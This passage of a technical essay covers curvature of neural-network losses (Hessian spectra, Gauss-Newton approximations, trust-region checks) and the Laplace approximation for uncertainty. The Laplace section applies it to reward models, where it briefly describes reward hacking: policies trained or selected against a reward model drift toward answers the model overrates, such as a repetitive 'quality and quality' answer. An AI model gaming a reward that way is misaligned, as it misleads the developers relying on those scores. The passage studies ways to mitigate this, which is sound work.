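In 2016 and 2017, Sagun and colleagues computed exact eigenvalues for networks small enough to make this feasible. In 2019, Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao were among the first to apply the Lanczos method to image classifiers. This early work found a dense mass of eigenvalues near zero and a few large ones, roughly one per class.

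Meterez and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger model, a language model with 150 million parameters. In the runs with small and medium batches, there were about as many large eigenvalues as tokens in the vocabulary (8,192), which are the language model's equivalent of a classifier's classes. Their eigenvectors lay mostly in the layer that turns the model's internal state into a score for each token. The remaining eigenvalues followed a power law as far down as the method could resolve, with the $i$-th largest eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix proportional to about $i^{-0.96}$.

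Eigenvalues that follow a power law have no gap between large and small values, so no natural threshold separates flat directions from curved ones. If the $i$-th eigenvalue is roughly proportional to $1/i$, making the damping constant ten times smaller increases the number of directions counted as curved by a factor of about ten. The number of directions that appear flat therefore depends largely on the constant the user chooses.

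The true Hessian of this model still had negative eigenvalues at the end of training. They were most prominent after Meterez and colleagues rescaled the weights as Adam, their optimiser, does. In the run with the largest batches, the negative eigenvalues of the rescaled Hessian were much larger in magnitude than the positive ones. Almost all of that negative curvature was in one type of layer. Meterez and colleagues suspect it comes from units that hardly ever activate, because Adam greatly scales up their tiny gradients. The problem is probably milder for tools that use the Hessian without this rescaling.

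Granziol and Juarev measured the largest model so far, OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, and also found very large negative eigenvalues. They took these as a sign that the model had not memorised the test text. The result is weak evidence about the curvature at the end of the model's own training, because the test text was a standard Wikipedia collection in pieces of 64 tokens. OpenAI has not published the training data, so there is no reason to expect the weights to minimise the loss on that text. The run also used only 10 Lanczos steps, which is enough to find the extremes of the spectrum but not to describe the distribution of eigenvalues near zero.

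### What a zero eigenvalue can mean

Some directions are flat because of an exact symmetry, a change of weights that leaves the network's output the same for every input. For example, a classifier usually turns its output scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same number to every output bias therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, however large the number. The loss stays constant along this direction, so the quadratic model is right at any distance.

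A zero eigenvalue can also belong to a direction tangent to a curved valley, as in the two-weight network. That network has a symmetry too, because multiplying $a$ by a nonzero number and dividing $b$ by it preserves the output $ab$. But this symmetry moves the weights along the curve $ab=1$, so a straight step of $(t,-t)$ leaves the valley and raises the loss to $t^4/2$.

Curvature can also be zero because the loss at first grows more slowly than a parabola, with no valley at all. For example, a network might use a single weight $w$ twice, so that its output for input 1 is $w^2$. If the target is 0, the loss is $w^4/2$ and its second derivative at $w=0$ is zero, but any movement away from that point raises the loss. The exponent affects basin volume, and the local learning coefficient accounts for it.

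Measuring the loss along a straight line can't distinguish the curved valley from slow growth, since the loss is $t^4/2$ in both examples. They differ in whether moving in other directions can undo the increase. After a step of $(1,-1)$ in the two-weight network, raising both weights by 0.414 brings the loss back to zero. In a large network, one can test this by holding the displacement along the flat direction fixed and training the remaining directions for a few steps. If the loss returns to its old level, the direction was tangent to a valley.

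Deeper networks can also have zero curvature at points that aren't minima. For a network with three weights, output $abc$ and target 1, the gradient and the whole Hessian are zero at $a=b=c=0$, although the loss there is 0.5 and could fall to 0. *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the general case, in which a completely inactive path through more than two weight matrices gets its only quadratic curvature from the weight penalty. A tool would then report positive curvature that contains no information about the data.

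### Approximate symmetries

Neural networks have too few exact symmetries to explain why so many Hessian eigenvalues are near zero. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, argue that most of these eigenvalues come from approximate symmetries.

Kühn and Rosenow started from a network with two layers of weights and no activation function, so that its output is $W_2W_1x$. Replacing $W_1$ with $MW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2M^{-1}$ leaves this output unchanged for any invertible matrix $M$. With 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs, this symmetry makes 400 of the 460 directions in weight space exactly flat at a minimum. They then gradually introduced ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero. Twenty of the 400 zero eigenvalues stayed at zero, because one can still scale up a hidden unit's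 incoming weights and scale down its outgoing ones by the same factor without changing the output. Almost all the others rose smoothly with the square of the strength of the nonlinearity and remained small even for full ReLU. Their eigenvectors stayed close to the symmetry directions of the linear network.

The test on real data used a three-layer ReLU network with 410,880 weights, trained on CIFAR-10. A linear comparison network predicted 900 directions with substantial curvature. The ReLU network's first 5,000 eigenvectors covered about 95 percent of those directions, so the other 400,000 or so eigenvectors lay almost entirely within the comparison network's flat directions.

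This is good evidence for small fully connected networks. The network classified only 53 percent of test images correctly. Kühn and Rosenow also rescaled the inputs to separate the effect of symmetry from the effect of input directions in which the images hardly vary, and the division was less sharp without the rescaling. They expect the same mechanism in the fully connected parts of Transformers but did not test it there.

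If they are right, much of the flatness in a network comes from its architecture and shows little about what the network has learned. In that case, many flat directions are probably tangent to curved valleys, because rescaling or rotating the weights moves them along curves.

The zero eigenvalues also depend on convergence. Kühn and Rosenow point out that a symmetry guarantees zero curvature in the Hessian only at a stationary point. Elsewhere, the remaining gradient gives the loss curvature along the symmetry direction, which is why the two-weight network has an eigenvalue of −0.21 at $a=b=1.1$. The Gauss-Newton matrix, however, has zero curvature in the symmetry direction at any setting of the weights.

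### Splitting the Hessian

To see what the Gauss-Newton matrix leaves out, write $z$ for the network's outputs on one example and $\ell(z)$ for the loss as a function of those outputs. By the chain rule, the slope for weight $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}=\sum_a \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_a}\,\frac{\partial z_a}{\partial\theta_i}.$$

Both factors depend on the weights, so differentiating again with the product rule gives two terms:

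$$H=\underbrace{J^\top H_z J}_{\text{Gauss-Newton matrix}}+\underbrace{\sum_a \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_a}\,\nabla^2 z_a}_{\text{residual term}}.$$

Here $J$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and $H_z$ holds the second derivatives of $\ell$ with respect to the outputs. For squared error and cross-entropy, $H_z$ has no negative eigenvalues. Since $v^\top J^\top H_zJv=(Jv)^\top H_z(Jv)$, the Gauss-Newton matrix has none either, so any negative curvature in $H$ comes from the residual term. For the full training loss, we average both terms over the examples.

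In the two-weight network, $J=(b,a)$ and $H_z=1$, so

$$H=\begin{pmatrix} b^2 & ab\\ ab & a^2\end{pmatrix}+(ab-1)\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The residual term is proportional to the prediction error, $ab-1$. For squared-error losses in general, *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) bounds the gap between the two matrices by the sum of the absolute errors times the largest curvature of any single error.

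A language model can't predict every token with certainty, so its errors never vanish, but they can cancel on average. With cross-entropy, $\partial\ell/\partial z_a$ is the predicted probability of token $a$, minus 1 if $a$ is the token that actually came next. If the next tokens really occur with the predicted probabilities, this derivative is zero on average, and so is the residual term. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi, 2024) similarly notes that the term disappears when the labels are drawn from the model's own predictions. The Gauss-Newton matrix can therefore be accurate even if the loss is high, but it is less trustworthy on text where the model's probabilities are systematically wrong.

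Even a small residual term matters in flat directions, because the other curvature terms are small there too. Adding a penalty $\gamma(a^2+b^2)$ to the loss of the two-weight network moves the minimum to $a=b=\sqrt{1-2\gamma}$. The true curvature along $(1,-1)$ is then $4\gamma$, half from the penalty and half from the residual term. The Gauss-Newton matrix plus the penalty gives only $2\gamma$, so a Laplace approximation that uses it has twice the variance in that direction that the true curvature would give, no matter how small $\gamma$ is.

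The spectra measured by Meterez and colleagues fit this. Without Adam's rescaling, the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix agreed. The smaller eigenvalues fell more slowly with rank $i$ for the Hessian, roughly as $i^{-0.65}$ compared with $i^{-0.96}$ for the Gauss-Newton matrix. If the two spectra are equal at some rank and those exponents hold over a hundredfold increase in $i$, the Hessian eigenvalue at the higher rank is about four times as large as its Gauss-Newton counterpart.

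Dropping the residual term also discards information about how the network's internal features change as the weights move. Dauphin and colleagues show that this information can affect training. They added a penalty on the length of the gradient, which makes each update depend on a Hessian-gradient product. Without the penalty, an ImageNet classifier was equally accurate with ReLU and with GELU, a smooth alternative. Adding the penalty raised accuracy with GELU and lowered it with ReLU. They then changed only the second derivatives in the software, adding them for ReLU and removing them for GELU, and found that these derivatives controlled whether the penalty helped.

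In ReLU networks, even a Hessian computed without approximation leaves out what happens when a step switches a unit on or off. ReLU's second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where software also sets it to zero.

### Comparing actual and predicted changes in loss

A spectrum describes the curvature at one point, and none of these measurements shows how far the quadratic model stays accurate. To find out, choose a direction $u$, move a distance $t$ along it, and divide the actual change in loss by the predicted one:

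$$\rho(t)=\frac{L(\theta^*+tu)-L(\theta^*)}{t\,g^\top u+\tfrac12t^2\,u^\top Hu}.$$

If $\rho$ stays near 1 as $t$ grows, the quadratic model holds over that distance. For the two-weight network, starting from $a=b=1$ and changing both weights equally, the results are:

| Step | Actual rise | Predicted rise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.022 | 0.020 | 1.10 |
| (−0.1, −0.1) | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.90 |
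| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.781 | 0.5 | 1.56 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.281 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| (1, 1) | 4.5 | 2 | 2.25 |
| (−1, −1) | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |

When the prediction is a rise, a ratio above 1 means the loss rises faster than predicted, so in that direction a Laplace approximation will be too wide and a basin volume too large. A ratio between 0 and 1 means the opposite, and a negative ratio means the loss fell. Stepping both ways along the direction helps identify which terms cause the mismatch. Third-order terms push the ratio up on one side and down on the other, as they do here. If the ratio moves the same way on both sides, fourth-order terms are the more likely cause.

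Ratios below 1 may be common. *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation* (Ma, Kunin and colleagues, 2022) found that the quadratic usually holds only very close to a minimum and that farther out the loss grows more slowly than a parabola.

Optimisation researchers have long used this ratio in *trust-region methods*, which limit each step to a region where they trust the quadratic. *Estimation of discrete choice models with hybrid stochastic adaptive batch size algorithms* (2020) describes the standard version, which shrinks the region when the ratio is small, leaves it unchanged when the ratio is near 1 and extends it when the ratio is large. A large ratio means the loss fell by more than predicted, which is good for an optimiser but still a prediction error for a safety tool. The ratio is also more reliable for checking the quadratic than for controlling the region's size. *A consistently adaptive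 trust-region method* (2024) notes that methods which set the size from the ratio alone converge slowly on some smooth functions. *NestyNet. I. Physics Functions Are Hard to Fit with Neural Networks* (2026) records the ratio throughout training but does not use it to accept or reject steps.

Random directions are a poor choice for this test. *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions* (Böttcher and Wheeler, 2022) shows that the expected curvature along a random direction is the average of all the Hessian's eigenvalues, which can hide a saddle point, where the loss curves upward in some directions and downward in others. If a network with a million weights has 10 eigenvalues of 100, 1,000 of −0.5, and zeros otherwise, the average is 0.0005, so a plot along a random direction will probably look like a very shallow bowl. Böttcher and Wheeler recommend the eigenvectors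 with the largest positive and negative curvature, which the Lanczos method also provides. It is even better to test the step that the tool itself assumes, such as deleting a weight or moving to a sample from the Laplace Gaussian, with the tool's own curvature matrix in the denominator.

In a flat direction, the predicted change in loss is close to zero, so dividing the actual change by it can give a huge ratio even if the error is harmless. The difference between the actual and predicted loss is a more sensible measure there. Both losses must be computed on the same data, with enough numerical precision to detect small changes. The bfloat16 format common in training has a relative rounding error of about 0.004, so at a loss of 2.5 it can't represent a change much smaller than 0.01.

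Meterez and colleagues continued training on local quadratic approximations of the loss, and also on a version that treats the network as linear in its weights but keeps the exact cross-entropy. In the run with the smallest batches, starting from 70 percent of the way through training, the linearized version stayed within 10 percent of the true fall in loss for 4.5 percent of the training budget, compared with 1 percent for the quadratic. Much of the quadratic's error in that run therefore came from replacing cross-entropy with a parabola rather than from the network's own nonlinearity. The good agreement late in training also depended on a falling learning rate. With a constant rate, the approximations tracked the real run very poorly.

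### Evidence from second-order optimisers

Optimisers that use curvature also test the quadratic model, since they repeatedly jump towards the point where it predicts the lowest loss. *Newton's method* takes the step $-H^{-1}g$, using the exact Hessian. In *Nonlinear Discretizations and Newton's Method*, Rowan (2025) used this method to train a network with 140 weights to reproduce a simple sine wave. In 9 of 10 runs, the network converged to an output of zero everywhere. The Hessian there had both positive and negative eigenvalues, so this was a saddle point, not a minimum. Adam fitted the same wave without difficulty. Newton's method also failed in 4 of 5 runs with a different activation function and in all 5 runs on a differential equation.

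Newton's method moves toward a point with zero gradient, whether or not it is a minimum. Suppose the two-weight network starts at $a=b=0.3$, where the loss is 0.41. The curvature along $(1,1)$ is −0.73, so the Newton step goes uphill, to $a=b=-0.07$. The next step lands almost exactly on the saddle point at zero, where the loss is 0.5.

The Gauss-Newton matrix has a curvature of 0.18 in the same direction, so its step points towards the solution at $a=b=1$ but overshoots to $a=b=1.82$, where the loss is 2.6. A *line search*, which tries several fractions of the step and keeps the best, would fix this.

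The same combination works in language models. In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 150 million parameters using the full Gauss-Newton matrix. With very large batches, they reached their target loss in 54 steps, compared with 292 for SOAP, a strong existing optimiser. Each Gauss-Newton step involved many smaller steps on the quadratic, and their implementation ran about 1.5 times slower than standard training. They found the line search essential for stability.

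These results are compatible with Rowan's. He argues that practical second-order methods succeed because they discard or reverse the true Hessian's negative curvature. One such method, from *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014), replaces each eigenvalue with its absolute value. Rowan used tiny networks and light damping, so his experiments don't show how often an exact Newton method would fail on a large model. However, the uphill step follows from the Newton formula and can happen in a model of any size.

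The success of Gauss-Newton optimisers only partly supports using the same matrix in safety tools. An optimiser needs a direction that lowers the loss. It can correct the step length with a line search, and it computes a new quadratic after every step. An influence function or a Laplace approximation takes both the direction and the length from a single quadratic, with no correction afterwards.

The evidence is also mixed on whether one can treat each layer separately, as practical approximations such as EK-FAC do. Abreu and colleagues needed only 78 steps when they ignored all curvature between layers, still far fewer than with SOAP. Granziol and Juarev multiplied the true Hessian of a model with 600 million parameters by random vectors, with and without the interactions between its 28 layers. Leaving out the interactions caused a relative error of 94 percent. This may be partly because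 a random vector changes all the layers at once, so the result for each layer includes the combined effect of 27 others. Even if each interaction is weaker than the curvature within a layer, together they can outweigh it. An optimiser can still work despite that error if the loss falls, but a tool that reports the size of an effect may be too inaccurate to use.

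## Estimating a model's uncertainty with the Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation uses the inverse curvature as its entire estimate of uncertainty, so an error in the size of the curvature directly changes that estimate. In AI safety, people mainly want the estimate to flag inputs on which they should not trust a model's output, and reward models are an important case.

A *reward model* scores a language model's answers. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. They then either train the language model to earn high scores or use *best-of-n sampling*, generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates, a problem known as reward overoptimisation or reward hacking. Overrated answers tend to differ from the reward model's training data, so lowering scores where the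 reward model's uncertainty is high could help.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement and trained a 70-million-parameter one on its preference labels. They then used the smaller model's scores to choose among up to 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, after subtracting from each score a multiple of either the standard deviation or the variance that the Laplace approximation gave for that answer.

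Without the penalty, the large model's rating of the chosen answers rose at first and then fell as the number of candidates grew. The penalty helped considerably, and penalising the variance worked perhaps slightly better than penalising the standard deviation. To illustrate severe overoptimisation, Yang and colleagues print an answer, produced during reinforcement learning, that repeats phrases such as "quality and quality". The small model scored it at 7.1 and the large one at −0.9. The experiment is encouraging, but the judge was a model rather than a human, and both it and the reward model were small by current standards.

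Uncertainty estimates can also reduce the amount of human labelling. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses them to decide which pairs of answers to show to people.

### The procedure and its choices

The user starts from the trained weights $\theta^*$, chooses which weights to treat as uncertain and holds the others fixed. The covariance of the chosen weights is

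$$\Sigma = (G+\lambda I)^{-1},$$

where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix summed over the training examples. The constant $\lambda$ is the *prior precision*. It expresses the assumption that, before any data, each weight has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/\lambda$. In the formula it does the same job as damping.

*A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) explains that weight decay during training amounts to such a prior. A penalty of $\tfrac12\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ on the summed loss corresponds to a prior precision of $\lambda$. If training averages the loss over $N$ examples, the same penalty corresponds to $N\lambda$. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, gives formulas that mix these two conventions, fitting the weights with an averaged loss but adding $\lambda$ to a summed curvature.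 It uses roughly 62,000 preference pairs and $\lambda=0.01$, so the training penalty corresponds to a precision of about 620, but the formulas add only 0.01.

The Laplace approximation takes the least computation when it treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain. The reward model from the work on human labelling has only about 512 of these weights. The loss also has a proper minimum with respect to them, and its Hessian there equals the Gauss-Newton matrix. The drawback is that the weights in earlier layers are treated as certain. If those layers turn an unfamiliar input into familiar-looking features, the estimated uncertainty stays low.

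Another option is to treat a fine-tuning adapter's weights as uncertain. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) freezes each large weight matrix, adds the product $BA$ of two thin matrices to it, and trains only $A$ and $B$. Laplace-LoRA, the method Yang and colleagues applied to their reward model, puts the Gaussian over $A$ and $B$. The product $BA$ has the same symmetry as Kühn and Rosenow's two-layer linear network, so a rank-8 adapter has 64 exactly flat directions for each matrix it modifies.

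Even an adapter has too many weights for a full curvature matrix. If $A$ has rank 8 and takes 4,096 inputs, it has 32,768 weights, and their curvature matrix has about a billion entries. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the usual shortcut. The shortcut starts with the Fisher information matrix, which equals the Gauss-Newton matrix for cross-entropy, and keeps only the curvature within each layer. It then approximates each layer's block by combining a matrix for the layer's inputs with one for its outputs. For $A$, those two matrices have about 17 million entries in total.

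The last choice is how to get from uncertain weights to uncertain predictions. One can draw sets of weights from the Gaussian and run the network with each. Alternatively, one can *linearise* the network, replacing its output $f$ with

$$f(\theta,x)\approx f(\theta^*,x)+J(x)\,(\theta-\theta^*),$$

where $J(x)$ holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. The prediction then has a Gaussian distribution with the original output as its mean and $J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top$ as its variance. For a classifier, one can draw output scores from this Gaussian and average the resulting probabilities. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) does this, citing earlier evidence that sampling with the full covariance gives the most accurate and best calibrated predictions.

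### Sampling and linearising in the two-weight network

Suppose the two-weight network, with output $ab$ for input 1, has 1,000 observations that average 1. Each has noise with a variance of 1, and the prior precision is also 1. Apart from a constant, the summed loss with its penalty is

$$500\,(ab-1)^2+\tfrac12(a^2+b^2).$$

It has a minimum at $a=b\approx0.9995$, where the output is 0.999. There the Gauss-Newton matrix plus the prior has an eigenvalue of 1,999 in the direction $(1,1)$ and 1 in the direction $(1,-1)$, where all the precision comes from the prior.

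Let $u$ and $v$ be the distances that a sample lies from the minimum along these two directions. Their variances are $1/1999$ and 1. The output of the sampled network is

$$ab=\left(0.9995+\tfrac{u}{\sqrt2}\right)^2-\tfrac{v^2}{2}.$$

The last term averages 0.5, so the mean prediction is about 0.5, although the observations average 1. About 16 percent of the sampled networks give a negative output. These errors occur because the samples follow a straight line, while the valley of good solutions curves away from it.

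The linearised network has no $v^2$ term. Its output is $0.999+1.41\,u$, with a standard deviation of 0.032. This matches the usual standard error for the mean of 1,000 observations, $1/\sqrt{1000}$. In an example this small, one can also work out the exact posterior and compare:

| Method | Mean prediction | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.999 | 0.032 |
| Sampled weights, Gauss-Newton matrix | 0.499 | 0.71 |
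| Sampled weights, exact Hessian | 0.749 | 0.35 |
| Sampled weights, Gauss-Newton matrix without the interaction between $a$ and $b$ | 0.999 | 0.045 |
| Linearised network, Gauss-Newton matrix | 0.999 | 0.032 |

The exact Hessian does better than the Gauss-Newton matrix because the residual term doubles the curvature in the flat direction, but half of the error remains. Dropping the interaction between the two weights, as layer-by-layer approximations do, removes the bias by hiding the flat direction, but it also makes the standard deviation about 40 percent too large. A crude curvature matrix can therefore accidentally give better samples than an accurate one.

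### Why more data does not help

With a million observations instead of a thousand, the sampled networks still average 0.5, because the variance along the flat direction is still 1. The standard convergence theorem doesn't cover this network. *On the Convergence of the Laplace Approximation and Noise-Level-Robustness* (Schillings, Sprungk and Wacker, 2019) proves that the Laplace Gaussian approaches the exact posterior as the number of observations $n$ grows, with an error of order $n^{-1/2}$, but it assumes a single minimum with positive curvature in every direction. The two-weight network has a second minimum at $a=b\approx-0.9995$, and its curvature per observation along $(1,-1)$ is only $2/n$, which vanishes as the data accumulate.

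A degenerate Hessian can also make a linearised network's uncertainty estimates wrong. For example, the network that uses a single weight $w$ twice has output $w^2$. With 1,000 observations that average 0, its data loss is $500w^4$, which has no curvature at the minimum, $w=0$. The Laplace approximation therefore depends only on the prior and gives $w$ a standard deviation of 1, compared with 0.12 under the exact posterior. With more data, the exact standard deviation keeps shrinking while the Laplace estimate stays at 1. Linearising the network instead underestimates the uncertainty in its output. The derivative of $w^2$ is zero at $w=0$, so the linearised output has a standard deviation of 0, compared with about 0.016 under the exact posterior.

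### What linearising leaves open

A linearised network's uncertainty still depends heavily on the prior in flat directions. Suppose the two-weight network gets a second input, multiplied by a third weight $c$. If this input is 0 in every training example, the data provide no information about $c$. When the second input is 1 in a new example, the standard deviation of the prediction is about 1 if the prior precision is 1, and about 10 if the prior precision is 0.01. A tool that flags unfamiliar inputs should give higher uncertainty for this example, but the size of the increase comes entirely from the prior.

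Reward models with a linear last layer have this problem in a less obvious form. Training uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so any feature that depends on the prompt alone cancels out, and its weight keeps the prior variance. With a prior precision of 0.01 and a feature value of 1, this adds 100 to the variance of every answer to that prompt. If the penalty is on the variance, the extra 100 lowers all the scores equally and doesn't change the ranking. If the penalty is on the standard deviation, the extra 100 shrinks the differences between answers. Without it, two answers with variances of 1 and 4 would have standard deviations of 1 and 2. With it, the standard deviations are 10.05 and 10.20, so the penalty hardly distinguishes between the two answers.

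The Gaussian also describes only one solution. Another training run might reach weights that fit the data equally well but produce different outputs on new inputs, and the curvature around the first solution contains no information about those weights.

Finally, the result can depend on the *parameterisation*, meaning which weights represent a given function. The settings $a=b=1$ and $a=10$, $b=0.1$ give the same output. But with the Gauss-Newton matrix and a prior precision of 1, sampling weights gives a mean prediction of 0.5 around the first setting and 0.99 around the second. Linearising gives nearly the same answer at both, though the next part shows that this isn't guaranteed for networks with normalisation layers.

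Some variants of the method address the cause of this problem. Riemannian versions treat each sample as a starting direction and follow a path from the trained weights that curves with the loss surface. In the two-weight network, such a path can stay close to the curve $ab=1$, where the output is correct. Reparameterisation-invariant versions measure the distance between two settings of the weights by how much the predictions change, so rescaled copies of a network count as the same point. Both replace a single draw from a Gaussian with a path that must be traced step by step, which takes far more computation in a large network.

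### Choosing the prior precision for a non-converged model

Since the prior precision matters so much, one would like to learn it from the data. A classic method is to maximise the *model evidence*, the probability of the data averaged over all the weights that the prior allows. A higher value means that the prior and the model together predicted the data better. For a single prior precision, the Laplace approximation gives the logarithm of the evidence as

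$$-\tfrac12\left[\lambda\|\theta^*\|^2+\sum_i\log\left(1+\frac{h_i}{\lambda}\right)\right]+\text{constant},$$

where $h_i$ are the eigenvalues of $G$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero leads to

$$\lambda=\frac{1}{\|\theta^*\|^2}\sum_i\frac{h_i}{h_i+\lambda}.$$

The sum counts the directions in which the data outweigh the prior. For a given count, trained weights with a larger norm give a smaller precision and therefore wider error bars.

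In *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning*, Antorán, Janz and colleagues (2022) showed how this fails in modern networks. The formula assumes that the trained weights minimise the loss plus the penalty. Ordinary training rarely reaches such a minimum, and networks with normalisation layers have none. The length of their normalised weights depends partly on the learning rate and batch size. In a small regression example, the resulting error bars were wider than the spread of the data.

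Longer training did not solve the problem. Antorán and colleagues compared predictions from the standard evidence formula with those from their corrected version at several stages of training. The gap between the two grew as training continued, even in a network without normalisation layers.

They first recommend keeping the trained weights as the point at which to linearise the network, but using different weights in the evidence formula. The linearised network's loss is convex, so it has a true minimum even when the original network's loss has none. One finds that minimum, puts its weights into the formula to update the prior precision, and repeats until the weights and the prior precision stop changing. The original network's output remains the mean prediction, so accuracy doesn't change.

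The second recommendation is to give each group of normalised weights its own prior precision. To see why, consider a single normalised weight with derivative $J$ and curvature $h$. Making the weight $k$ times larger leaves the network's output unchanged but divides $J$ by $k$ and $h$ by $k^2$, so the variance of the prediction becomes

$$\frac{J^2/k^2}{h/k^2+\lambda}=\frac{J^2}{h+k^2\lambda}.$$

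If $J$, $h$ and $\lambda$ are all 1, increasing $k$ from 1 to 10 reduces the variance from 1/2 to 1/101 without changing the function. When the group has its own precision, choosing that precision by maximizing the evidence makes it proportional to $1/k^2$, and the variance no longer depends on $k$. A precision shared with other layers can't adjust in this way.

Antorán and colleagues measured the gains by the negative log-likelihood on test data, where lower is better. All versions made the same mean predictions, so any difference came from the error bars:

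| Network and task | Standard evidence, one precision | First recommendation | Both recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small ResNet, handwritten digits | 0.252 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| U-Net, image reconstruction | −1.164 | −1.793 | −2.240 |
| ResNet-50 with normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 0.570 | 0.190 | 0.194 |
| ResNet-50 without normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 0.412 | 0.249 | 0.193 |

The first recommendation accounts for most of the improvement on the classification tasks. The second matters a lot for the U-Net but makes almost no difference for the normalised ResNet-50. It also helps the ResNet-50 without normalisation layers, although the theory gives no reason to expect a gain there, and it makes a smaller network of that type worse.

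Antorán and colleagues computed the curvature exactly for the small networks, which had at most 46,000 weights, but needed the layer-by-layer approximation for ResNet-50. In *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*, Antorán Cabiscol (2024) later avoided that approximation by using stochastic gradient descent to draw samples from the posterior of the linearised network. This made the method feasible for a ResNet-50 with 25 million weights, trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs.

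### Results on language models

The evidence from language models is mixed. The most thorough comparison so far comes from Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of several sizes on multiple-choice questions and then applied Laplace-LoRA. Their main measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy. They also tested an *ensemble*, which averages the predictions of ten separately trained adapters, and *temperature scaling*, which adjusts all of a model's confidence levels with a single number fitted on held-out examples. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the errors were:

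| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary fine-tuning | Temperature scaling | Ensemble | Laplace-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.363 | 0.084 | 0.245 | 0.057 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.200 | 0.064 | 0.147 | 0.183 |
| 4 billion | 0.100 | 0.026 | 0.076 | 0.319 |
| 8 billion | 0.079 | 0.028 | 0.065 | 0.429 |
| 14 billion | 0.057 | 0.019 | 0.049 | 0.457 |

Laplace-LoRA was the best of these methods for the smallest model and by far the worst for the largest three. The 14-billion-parameter model with Laplace-LoRA answered 90 percent of the questions correctly, so overconfidence could account for a calibration error of at most 0.10. The large errors must therefore be mostly underconfidence, and the estimated variance was evidently much too large.

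A likely reason is that the models had fitted their training questions almost perfectly. When a model gives the correct answer a probability close to 1, the curvature of the cross-entropy is close to zero, so the Gauss-Newton matrix is also close to zero and the covariance is close to the prior's. Larger models fit the training questions more closely, which would explain why the error grows with size.

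With Laplace-LoRA, the 8-billion-parameter model's calibration error was also higher on datasets with fewer training questions. Every run used 5,000 steps with four questions each, so smaller training sets were repeated more often. The error was 0.429 on ARC-Challenge after about 18 passes through the training set, 0.351 on the easier ARC-Easy after about 9, and 0.071 on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, after about 4. Repetition may not be the only cause, because fewer training questions also mean less total curvature.

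Laplace-LoRA did much better on Winogrande, where the model chooses between two ways to complete a sentence. With 2,558 training examples, it gave the 4-billion-parameter model a calibration error of 0.035, compared with 0.141 for the ensemble and 0.125 for temperature scaling. But low confidence hurts the scores less on this task, because the model is right less often and its confidence can't fall below one half. With only 160 training examples, the model's negative log-likelihood was 0.653, not much better than the 0.693 from giving both options equal probability.

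The centre of the Gaussian may also contribute. Samplawski and colleagues centred it on adapters trained without weight decay, but the formula assumes that the centre is a minimum of the loss plus the prior penalty. They didn't test whether Antorán and colleagues' recommendations would help. They also found that Laplace-LoRA needed far more memory than the other methods as models grew.

Simplifying the curvature matrix can make the Laplace approximation's effect very small. *Toward Ethical AI Through Bayesian Uncertainty in Neural Question Answering* (2025) kept only the matrix's diagonal for the last layer of BERT, an older language model. The ordinary model was already fairly well calibrated, and the approximation changed its confidence only slightly.

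Temperature scaling is the better default for someone who only needs well-calibrated probabilities on familiar data. It takes almost no computation, and on ARC-Challenge it beat Laplace-LoRA at every size except the smallest.

### Comparison with ensembles under distribution shift

Safety applications depend more on what happens when inputs differ from the training data. Ensembles have an advantage here in principle, because separately trained members can reach different solutions, whereas the Laplace approximation covers only the region around one. However, ensembles multiply the compute needed for training.

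Samplawski and colleagues tested a vision-language model on yes-or-no questions about medical scans, adding increasing noise to the images. At the highest noise level, the ordinary model remained confident in its wrong answers, while Laplace-LoRA and several other Bayesian methods were much less confident. Temperature scaling did about as well, even though it rescales all predictions in the same way and so can't adjust for whether an input is unfamiliar. The test also measured confidence only on wrong answers, so a method could do well by lowering confidence everywhere, without being any better at separating reliable answers from unreliable ones.

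In another test, Samplawski and colleagues used each method's uncertainty to decide which training examples to label next. Ensembles did well, but Laplace-LoRA did poorly. The researchers suspect that the training sets, which began with ten examples, were too small to estimate the curvature well. Laplace-LoRA may therefore also do poorly at choosing questions for human raters.

For reward models, the Laplace approximation can complement an ensemble. In the best-of-n experiment, an ensemble clearly outperformed the single reward model, and adding Laplace penalties to the ensemble improved it further. Yang and colleagues computed the variance of the average reward of $m$ models as

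$$\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Lambda_i,$$

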